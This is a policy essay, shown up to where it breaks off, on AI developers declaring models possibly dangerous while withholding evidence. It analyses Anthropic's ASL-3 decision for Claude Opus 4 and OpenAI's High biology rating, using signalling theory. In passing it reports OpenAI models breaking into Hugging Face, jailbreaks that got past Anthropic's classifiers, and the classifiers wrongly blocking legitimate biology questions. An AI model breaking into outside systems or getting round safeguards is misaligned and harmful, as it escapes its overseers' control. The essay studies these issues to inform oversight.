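# Announcing that an AI model may be dangerous while withholding the evidence

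## What developers declare, what they withhold, and three ways to read it

The most capable AI models write software, plan laboratory work and find security flaws in computer systems. Those abilities could also help someone make a biological weapon or attack a hospital network, so developers test their models for dangerous uses before release. Since May 2025, some developers have announced that a new model is or might be dangerous while withholding some or all of the evidence. The main cases involve the American companies Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They run from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to a joint statement on cryptography in December 2026.

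Outsiders have difficulty judging a company's announcement that its AI model may be dangerous. The company has usually written the standard, run the tests and graded the results, and it also sells the model. Its warning that the model is too powerful to release freely is also a claim to have built a very powerful model. Yet a responsible company may be right to withhold the evidence that would settle whether the warning is justified.

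### How a company reaches the verdict

Most of these announcements refer to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that a developer defines in advance and that triggers stronger safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, saw an advantage in making safeguards conditional, because people who disagree about whether serious AI risks are close can still agree on what a company should do if a particular ability appears.

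OpenAI's version has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In OpenAI's summary, High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is High in biology if it gives novices, people with only basic relevant training, meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Researchers call this difference uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's success at a harmful task compared with other resources such as web search.

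To judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed beforehand that suggests the model may have reached the capability. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. The group can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for slower and costlier work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. The scores alone don't determine the decision, because the framework also calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board provides oversight. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.

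Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) serves a similar purpose, though the company has rewritten it several times since 2023. Early versions tied each threshold to a numbered set of safeguards. One set, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), guards against misuse of a model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anthropic first activated it for Claude Opus 4. The version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps the ASL-3 protections but otherwise calls for a reasoned case that the risk is low. In it, Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet say in detail beforehand which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

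The threshold is public, but developers do much of the measuring by private judgment. The threshold's wording also leaves room for judgment. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that the High threshold for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Developers can also change how much risk they accept. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but Fortune (2025) reported that after revising its framework in April 2025, the company would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable precautions, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. The framework requires OpenAI to acknowledge any such loosening publicly and to stay more protective than the rival.

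### Three claims that sound alike

"The model crossed the threshold" is a claim about the model that a good enough test could confirm or refute. OpenAI made this kind of unhedged claim in August 2026, when it said that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier models at the High threshold for cybersecurity.

"We cannot rule out that it did" is a claim about the developer's evidence. Treating a model as over a threshold because the developer cannot show otherwise may be called a precautionary designation. The RSP in force in 2025 required this. Anthropic explained that the stronger safeguards applied if a model reached a threshold, and also if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic used such wording for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did much the same two months later for ChatGPT Agent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*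 (2026), several developers said in 2025 that new models had set off early warning alerts or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

This wording recurs for a technical reason. Testers have to draw out a model's full ability with prompts, tools and extra training, a process called elicitation, and someone else may later do it better. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. A poor score on an easy test is decent evidence that a model is safe. Once models pass the easy tests, developers no longer have that evidence, and showing that the models *would* succeed at the real task takes much more work. But a developer can truthfully say it "cannot rule out" a danger whether or not the model later proves dangerous, even if it has run no tests. The statement is informative only if the developer made a serious attempt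 to rule the danger out, and outsiders need the evidence to know whether it did.

The claim "We found something dangerous" may involve no threshold. The RSP of July 2026 lists thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, for novel ones, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research. It lists none for hacking, so an Anthropic warning about a model's hacking ability does not by itself mean that the model has crossed a threshold under that policy. The December 2026 statement on cryptography likewise concerned particular discoveries rather than a threshold. Such findings can be the easiest to confirm, because a security flaw either works or doesn't. But without a threshold, the company has no rule set in advance for what it must do next.

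### What stays unpublished, and the reasons given

A developer can keep back quite different things, and each leaves outsiders with a different gap:

- Scores. Without them nobody can tell a narrow pass from a wide one.
- Test questions and tasks. A score of 80% means little to a reader who cannot see how hard the questions were.
- Threat models, meaning the developer's account of who might do harm, by what route, and which step the AI would make easier.
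- The rule that turns scores into a verdict. Sometimes there is nothing to withhold, because the developer decided case by case.
- Methods, such as how testers elicited the ability, or how a model found a flaw.
- The model itself, which would let outsiders run their own tests.

A developer can withhold a model and still publish evidence about it. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release but published a 244-page system card, the report on a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's announcement about Astra, a model still in development in August 2026, included neither scores nor a model to try. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cited "significant advancements" in internal tests, along with expert assessments, and concluded that the company could not rule out Critical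 capability.

The most obvious reason to withhold the evidence is that publishing it could be dangerous. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen might help someone else do the same work. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 allowed for this. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) quotes the clause under which companies would report dangerous-capability tests only to the extent that they could do so responsibly. Both companies' frameworks also allow them to redact information for safety reasons.

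Contamination is another reason to withhold test questions. If the questions reach the internet, later models may train on them, and the test then measures memory. Anthropic does not include contamination among the four reasons for redaction in its RSP (law, intellectual property, public safety and privacy), but it says the list is not complete.

Both frameworks mention commercial secrecy. Governments can also ask developers for restraint. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the US government's request. The RSP also allows for export controls and national security restrictions.

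These reasons justify withholding different kinds of evidence. Hazard is a good reason to withhold a laboratory protocol, but usually not a percentage. The risk of contamination is a reason to withhold test questions, but not results. Commercial secrecy is the least reassuring reason because it could be used to withhold almost anything. A private request from a government is as hard for outsiders to check as the evidence it covers. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes the related point that decisions about AI capabilities in general involve how and through which channels to reveal them, as well as whether to "conceal or reveal" them.

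### Advertising, precaution, accountability

One can read a declaration of danger as advertising. On this reading, the company wants customers, investors and officials to think its model is the strongest, and calling it dangerous is an effective way to suggest that. If advertising were the only motive, one would expect most declarations to come around launches and fundraising, to describe the ability vividly with little detail about the tests, and to do the company little harm. Few would concern abilities that frighten people without impressing buyers.

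On the precautionary reading, the company is unsure whether the model is dangerous and would rather protect too much than too little. If so, we would expect it to introduce safeguards with the declaration or before it, and those safeguards to block some legitimate users or delay a release. We would also expect the company to sometimes conclude later that it was overcautious, and to say so.

The declaration may also serve accountability, because a company that says publicly that its model has reached a threshold gives others something to hold it to. This reading requires more documentation than the other two. Readers would look for a threshold written before the test, a stated consequence for reaching it, and an outsider who has access to the withheld material and is free to disagree. A warning with no threshold and no way to check it can still be prudent, but it gives critics very little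 basis for holding the company to account.

All three readings can be true of the same text. In one sentence of its announcement about Astra, OpenAI both praised the model's progress in coding and warned of its danger. The announcement also named the threshold, quoted the definition and listed new restrictions, including a pause on internal work that did not meet them. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the resulting delays and computing demands. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring took computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used.

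That is a lot to give up for publicity, but not all of it resulted from the declaration. OpenAI said it also slowed down because other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of the restrictions began right after that break-in and would presumably have happened without the declaration.

A reputation for danger can cause harm that nobody planned. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, described how the White House abruptly began restricting Anthropic's models, which unsettled the market for cybersecurity tools. The reported causes were unauthorised access to restricted models and ways to bypass the safeguards on public ones, not Anthropic's warnings as such. Still, a company that calls its model dangerous can't be sure that only customers will act on the claim.

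### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists have a theory of when to believe an interested party. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, used "cheap talk" for communication that is costless, nonbinding and impossible to verify. Such talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a firm that must give a worker, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one without knowing her ability. Suppose an able Sally gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the other, while a less able Sally gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the other. Sally has no reason to lie in either case, so the firm can ask her about her ability.

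If the less able Sally also got 2 from the demanding job, perhaps because it paid better, both types would claim high ability, and the firm would learn nothing from the claim. A developer that always gains when people believe its model is powerful is in the same position. Real developers also fear regulation, lawsuits and nervous customers, so their interests are mixed. Farrell and Rabin explain that in mixed cases cheap talk can still convey some information, but only imprecisely, and less of it as the incentive to exaggerate grows.

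Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, contrasts cheap talk with verifiable information, where what a sender can say depends on the facts. Anyone can claim to have a working attack on a computer system, but only someone who has one can demonstrate it. When a developer withholds the demonstration, a claim that could have been verifiable becomes, for the public, something close to cheap talk. An attestation, in which an outside party states that it has seen the withheld material and that the material supports the claim, partly makes up for the missing demonstration.

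The other remedy is expense. A costly signal is a statement or act that is believable because it would be expensive for someone to whom it did not truly apply. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked this out for education. Suppose some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, since they find study easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least some level *y\** and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers will not bother if

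1 > 2 − *y\**, that is, if *y\** is above 1.

More productive workers will study if

2 − *y\**/2 > 1, that is, if *y\** is below 2.

Any required level between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly, even though education does nothing for productivity in this example. The sorting depends on the difference in cost. If study cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and a diploma would not distinguish them.

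Safeguards are a less clear signal than education. They spare a developer with a dangerous model some disasters and lawsuits, but only add expense for a developer with a harmless one. That difference makes safeguards some evidence of danger. However, either developer may get the same publicity, and a very cautious company will pay for safeguards whether or not its model is dangerous. Heavy safeguards are therefore fairly good evidence that a developer is careful, but weaker evidence that its model is dangerous.

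Imbrie, Daniels and Toner brought the idea to AI policy in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report for CSET. They define a costly signal as one whose sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm for backing down, which is a different emphasis from Spence's. They distinguish four mechanisms. Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a published threshold. Sunk costs are built in from the start, such as money spent on testing facilities. Installment costs are ongoing costs that fall due later, such as OpenAI's monitoring bill. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can earn them back over time, as with research that makes a model easier to interpret.

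A pledge is less credible if the developer can easily change it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first RSP committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic now says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It argues that a careful developer that stops while others continue may leave the world less safe. The argument is serious, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, and commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* held that the change broke promises many people had relied on. Whoever is right, a reader in late 2026 should give less weight to this kind of pledge than a reader in 2023 would have.

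Reputation may provide some of the credibility that formal pledges do not. Spence wrote about job applicants, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. Leading AI developers are few and release models every few months, so a false alarm or a missed danger could make a developer's next announcement less credible, but only if somebody eventually finds out. The meaning of a signal can also change as companies learn what earns them credit, a problem that *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises about AI companies' displays of good intentions.

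### How far a declaration should move an observer

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows the effect of caution. Suppose an observer initially thinks a new model has a 20% chance of meeting some threshold, and the developer makes a declaration in 90% of the cases where the model does meet it. The observer's revised probability after a declaration then depends on how often the developer also makes one when the model does not meet the threshold.

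Suppose the developer issues a declaration for half of the models that fall short of the threshold. Out of 1,000 models, 200 meet the threshold, and the developer issues a declaration for 180 of them. It also issues one for 400 of the 800 that fall short. The chance that a declared model meets the threshold is then 180 / (180 + 400), or 31%. If the developer raises a false alarm only 10% of the time, it issues a declaration for 80 of those 800 models, and the chance rises to 180 / (180 + 80), or 69%.

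The figures are invented, but the lesson carries over to real cases. A declaration from the more cautious developer is weaker evidence that its model is dangerous. The same arithmetic gives the meaning of silence:

| Declares when the model meets the threshold | Declares when it does not | Chance it meets the threshold, after a declaration | Chance it does, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 2.7% |
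| 90% | 50% | 31% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 50% | 33% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |

The third row shows a cautious developer, which accepts many false alarms in order to miss almost no dangerous models. Its declarations are then less informative and its silence more informative, which may be a good trade for public safety. The last row is pure cheap talk. The developer is equally likely to declare danger whether or not the model is dangerous, so the observer's estimate stays at 20%.

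Caution and salesmanship both raise the rate of false alarms, so observers cannot tell from a declaration alone which one motivated it. To estimate that rate, they would need to know which of the declared models turned out to fall below the threshold, and developers often withhold that evidence. It would help if developers later finished the tests and withdrew the label from models it did not fit. Anthropic left itself that option in May 2025, when it said that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if Claude Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold.

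## Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, together with a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, which stayed under the company's baseline protections, ASL-2. Opus 4 became the first model under ASL-3, because Anthropic thought it might help people with little training make a biological weapon. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the new safeguards.

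### Safeguards first, verdict later

The threshold was CBRN-3, named for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), released with the model, sets it at the point where a model can "significantly assist" people with only "basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, making or using such weapons. A basic STEM background means something like an undergraduate science degree, and Anthropic compared the model's help with what people could do using 2023 tools. The definition does not quantify "significantly".

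Three months earlier, in the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic had warned that it expected later models to approach or cross the CBRN-3 threshold soon. It concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold to stay under ASL-2, but the model had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for biological weapons work. After that launch, Anthropic decided to put its next top model under ASL-3 even if nobody had yet shown that this was necessary. It wanted the protections in place before they became compulsory, and it expected them to need a lot of refinement.

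Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two Claude 4 models says the company adopted the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution because it had not been able to rule out ASL-3 capabilities. According to the ASL-3 report, Anthropic had already decided to use the safeguards before it had the test results. Both accounts can be true, since a company can plan a step and later find a good reason for it. But if Anthropic was going to activate ASL-3 for its next top model anyway, the activation alone is almost no evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous, and any such evidence has to come from the tests.

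### The biology tests

Anthropic distinguishes tests that can rule out a danger from tests that can confirm one. Tests that can confirm a danger are harder to run and usually need human participants. For Opus 4, Anthropic concentrated on tests that could rule danger out, so the results were always more likely to be "safe" or "don't know" than "dangerous".

In the most informative test, Anthropic recruited participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and gave groups of eight to ten up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. Other participants also had a version of Claude with research tools and no safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

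The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. Anthropic measures uplift as the ratio of the two averages, which was 2.53× for Opus 4. It was 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and, in an earlier round, 1.53× for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had set 2.8× as the most uplift that would keep the risk acceptable, and 5× as the level at which a model would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the 2.8× threshold, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out ASL-3.

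That caution was reasonable, because a ratio of two averages from such small groups is imprecise. If the 13 points describe the spread between individual participants, the standard error of each average is about 4 points with nine people in a group. Moving the two averages that far in opposite directions gives an uplift between 2.0× and 3.3×. If the 13 points are instead the margin of error on the averages themselves, the range is 1.3× to 6.3×, which includes both thresholds.

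The upper threshold may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, pointed out that five times the control group's score would be 125%. Anthropic does not specify whether the scale runs past 100%. It also offered an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it would have required a score of 105%. On that reading, and if scores stop at 100%, the trial could clear the model or leave the question open, but it could not show that the model was dangerous.

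All the participants, whether or not they used Claude, made critical errors in their plans. Anthropic itself calls text-based trials much weaker proxies for carrying out such plans, which also takes materials, persistence and hands-on skill. Even so, few companies had run similar trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind, although Ho and Berg mention an earlier one for Meta's Llama 3.

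Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also spent three days red-teaming the models, questioning them to probe for risks. Anthropic asked them to judge, with no fixed pass mark, whether releasing Opus 4 without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. They reported that Opus 4 posed substantially higher risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

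The most worrying results came from the long-form virology tasks, in which a model works through the steps of acquiring a pathogen, including designing genetic sequences and writing laboratory protocols. A score below 50% would rule out ASL-3 capability, a score above 80% would rule it in, and scores in between called for more testing. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Both scores allow for five attempts, and the second is also the best result from several versions of the model. This is the right way to look for a danger, but it gives higher scores than a typical attempt would.

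| Test | What Anthropic would have counted as concerning | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Uplift above 2.8×; significant added risk at 5× | 2.53× |
| Expert red-teaming | No fixed threshold | More risk in some steps, with critical errors |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Above 80% | 83% |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | Above 80% | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | The expert average of 22.1% | Above it, as was Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
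| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Expert level on more than 80% of 33 questions | Better than experts on 17 of 33 |
| Evading DNA synthesis screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Workable or evasive designs, but none that were both |
| General laboratory biology (LAB-Bench) | Human level on all four parts | Human level on three |

The results in the table conflict. On one task, Opus 4 passed the threshold for ruling the danger in, but in the planning trial it stayed on the safe side of the threshold for ruling the danger out. On the knowledge questions, it did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had cleared, though human grading made those scores unreliable. "We cannot rule it out" is a fair description of these results. However, Anthropic did not publish a rule for combining the tests, so nobody outside the company could determine the correct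 verdict from the scores.

Deloitte helped produce much of the evidence. Besides grading the trial and doing the red-teaming, it wrote the knowledge questions, helped develop the virology tasks and advised Anthropic on its threat models, probably because few firms can do such work. Its involvement makes these tests less independent of each other than their number suggests, and Anthropic was its client.

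Ho and Berg thought the tests used across the industry did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but they found the danger plausible enough to call the activation of ASL-3 "largely justified". Sceptics can still object that written tests do not measure practical skill in a laboratory or access to one. The same evidence would have been far too weak to support a claim that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

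### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic published most of the scores, but kept back much of what a reader would need to interpret them.

- It gave no details of the threat models it had prioritised. Anthropic said it wanted "to avoid inadvertently increasing the likelihood of attempted misuse".
- It withheld some of the thresholds and results for its CBRN tests, which Anthropic described as sensitive.
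- It did not publish the questions, tasks or grading rubrics for its own bioweapons tests, and gave no separate reason for this.
- It published no nuclear or radiological results. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has assessed Claude models for these risks since February 2024. To protect sensitive nuclear information, it gives even Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance.
- It redacted Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) to remove company secrets, information that could help attackers, and analyses that were still preliminary. Where the RSP asked for a compelling case that Anthropic had mapped the threats, the public version states only that the details are "internal only".

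The reason for withholding the threat models is persuasive. If a company with expert advisers names the most promising route to a pandemic weapon, it does the first part of an attacker's work. But without the threat models, readers cannot tell whether the tests covered the right route. The danger of disclosure is a much weaker reason for withholding the other details that Ho and Berg found missing from developers' reports, such as the range of possible scores or whether testers had tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. Ho and Berg accepted that secrecy was partly about safety but doubted that this was "the full story".

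Anthropic had little evidence about chemical weapons to withhold, because it ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the US and UK governments' AI institutes. The threshold named four kinds of weapon, but Anthropic's published case covered only biological weapons, as did its new classifiers at first.

Anthropic shared more with some outsiders than with the public. It gave its complete CBRN assessment to its red-teaming and pre-release testing partners, and promised the two government institutes a minimally redacted copy of its report on the model's capabilities. Both institutes also tested Opus 4 before release. The system card does not include their conclusions, so the public got no confirmation from them that the withheld material supported Anthropic's judgment.

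### What the safeguards cost

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, other language models that read what users type and what Claude answers, and block a narrow class of harmful biological content. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and plainly harmless requests. They were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defences across many questions. Anthropic worried less about a single leaked fact because its experts believed an attacker would need repeated help over a long period.

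Classifiers require additional computing power, an amount Anthropic called "moderate", and they sometimes block legitimate work. Anthropic expected this to affect only a narrow range of traffic. In a test described in the redacted Anthropic report, the classifiers wrongly blocked 17.9% of a set of graduate-level biology questions, and 21.5% after Anthropic retrained them against new jailbreaks. These errors would mainly affect biologists, since ordinary users seldom ask such questions. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption, which requires vetting.

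Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. An employee who needs access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and company computers block software that is not on an approved list. The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which would give Anthropic time to notice. In May 2025 these limits were still preliminary. The company reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks, just inside the 5–10% range expected under its standard.

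Outsiders can observe very little of this. Customers can see refusals and complain about them. Researchers invited to Anthropic's bug bounty programme receive test questions related to the threat model and try to get past the classifiers, for rewards that ran from $1,500 to $26,000. TIME's Perrigo reports in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that by launch day the programme had found one universal jailbreak, which Anthropic fixed after paying the finder $25,000. The programme is a real check on the safeguards, but getting past the classifiers does not show a researcher whether the answers they block would help anyone build a weapon. For the limits on outbound data and most of the other security controls, the public has to rely on Anthropic's word, supported by general security certifications and outside audits.

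Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard on 14 May, eight days before the launch. The older text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people Anthropic had to guard against. The new one excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones, a group that includes employees who can get access to systems handling the weights. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), CBRN-3 concerns large numbers of people getting unguarded access, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is plausible, but a standard is less useful for holding a company to account if the company relaxes it a week before having to meet it.

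The safeguards were still more than talk. Anthropic spent money and staff time on them and frustrated some customers, and it could have avoided most of this by saying nothing. But it still released the model. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had managed to introduce ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". A careful developer might accept such costs even for a harmless model.

### The missing definition of ASL-4

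In its first RSP, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Such a promise stops a company from defining the next level after seeing what its new model can do. When Opus 4 came out under ASL-3, critics objected that Anthropic still had not publicly defined ASL-4, even though it claimed to have ruled out that the model needed ASL-4 safeguards.

Anthropic had dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, seven weeks before the launch. It explained in the policy's changelog that the promise "would add unnecessary complexity", because dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels. The company would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On its website, Anthropic described that version of the policy as "minor updates".

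Anthropic told its critics that the 2023 policy was out of date. Since October 2024, "ASL" had referred to sets of safeguards rather than models. Anthropic also said that its policy did define the abilities that would require protections beyond ASL-3. This was true of biology, for which the March 2025 version had added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

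Anthropic also tested Opus 4 against that higher threshold. The model scored clearly below the bar for concern on four of six computational biology tasks. An expert who spent two days with it thought it unlikely to help other experts to a worrying degree. It averaged 0.45 on questions about creative biological engineering, compared with 0.41 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Anthropic admitted that this test had no clear threshold. It also described its work on ASL-4 threat models as "still preliminary". The 2023 promise had covered both a description of the dangerous abilities and warning-sign tests fixed in advance, and the critics found the tests missing.

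Anthropic could also make the technical argument that it had never determined that Opus 4 reached the ASL-3 threshold, so the old promise arguably would not have applied even if it had still been in force. This is a bad argument for anyone who wants precautionary designations to mean something, because a company could use it to treat every new model as dangerous "for now" and put off the next obligation indefinitely.

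Anthropic was probably right that Opus 4 was well short of ASL-4, since nothing in the published results suggests the model could come close to replacing a state's weapons scientists. But the change to its policy made Anthropic's promises less valuable. GovAI argued about the larger 2026 rewrite that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow. That is a good defence of changing a promise openly, but calling this change "minor updates" was not very open.

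### What Jared Kaplan told TIME

In a TIME exclusive published on the day of the launch, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". He described the user he had in mind as "a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh", who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. He said that most terrorists might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID had killed millions.

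The interview can easily be read as advertising, since it coincided with a product launch and linked the product to a pandemic. Kaplan said people using Opus 4 had performed at a "significantly greater" level than people using Google or earlier models, but the article gives no scores and does not mention the critical errors in every participant's plan. The evidence Anthropic withheld included the "modeling" he cited, so readers could not check the most alarming claim.

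Kaplan also hedged. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," he said, but it was close enough that "we can't rule it out". He would not claim that the safeguards were perfect. Anthropic published its test scores on the same day, including the uplift figure that fell below its own threshold for concern, which would be unusual if the announcement were an advertisement. The caveat also reached general readers through NBC DFW, a local news station in Texas, which reported that Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the benchmark.

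Skill with pathogens is also a poor selling point, because few customers want it and it brings refusals and scrutiny. Ho and Berg worried about the opposite incentive, that developers might test or report too little to avoid the friction of extra safeguards. The charge that Anthropic was advertising is weak when applied to the decision to activate ASL-3 and stronger when applied to the comparison with COVID. Kaplan told the public accurately what Anthropic was afraid of, but someone who read only the interview would have overestimated the evidence for it.

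### A question that Anthropic did not settle

Anthropic had left itself the option of lifting the ASL-3 protections if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it does not appear to have ever announced whether the model was. By August 2025, when it released Opus 4.1, Anthropic had turned its attention to the next threshold, ASL-4. The biology section of its *Claude 4.1 System Card* begins with tests for ruling out ASL-4 and lists the ASL-3 tests as additional. In a later account of the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic still called it precautionary and said only that it "could no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with basic scientific training.

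In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that biology had become a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. It had also supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were ambiguous too. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but it conceded that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action.

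This unusually frank admission weakens the precautionary designation as a tool. The designation gave Anthropic a reason to build safeguards, but it was much less useful for convincing anyone else, since "we don't know" is a poor argument for asking others to take burdensome action.

Anthropic has since changed the policy's wording more than its substance. The July 2026 version calls the lower threshold "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production". The model must still "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, but the definition no longer covers nuclear and radiological weapons, and the weapon must now have serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher threshold, revised in May 2026, no longer mentions state programmes. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of the few hundred specialists worldwide who could otherwise help the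 team develop a novel weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

Testing has continued under new names, but it has not become much more decisive. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial in which average scores rose from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with the model, an uplift of about 2.5×. Anthropic had measured almost exactly the same uplift for Opus 4, though the trials differed and the match may be a coincidence. When the control group scores about a quarter of the marks, even a perfect plan can produce an uplift of only about 4×, so the ratio is a poor way to tell strong models apart. Participants using Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using an earlier model, Opus 4.6.

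By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to that model's system card. This judgment came sixteen months after the launch of Opus 4 and concerned a much stronger model, so it doesn't show whether the first declaration was a false alarm.

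## ChatGPT Agent and the High biology rating, July 2025

OpenAI made its first declaration of this kind eight weeks after the launch of Claude Opus 4. On 18 June, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) had said that OpenAI expected its upcoming models to reach the High threshold in biology. At the time, the company still placed o3, a reasoning model released in April, below that threshold.

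OpenAI intended to act before it had proof. It conceded that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would make a bioweapon, and it thought it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. It had already added early versions of these safeguards to o3 and other models that it rated below High. As with Anthropic's early decision on ASL-3, this planning makes the later declaration weaker evidence about the particular model. The declaration was also less of a burden for OpenAI than it would have been for a company with no safeguards in place.

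OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July. It combined deep research, which compiles reports from many web pages, with Operator, which controls a web browser, and it could also run code. *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) announced that OpenAI would "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. By OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. The company did not have "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT Agent could do this, but it had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

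Like Anthropic's "not yet determined", that wording committed OpenAI to safeguards but left open how likely it thought the danger was.

### Small gains and a fixed threshold

OpenAI's main argument was that recent gains, though each might look minor in isolation, could together carry a model across the High threshold. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and ChatGPT Agent was an incremental improvement on them.

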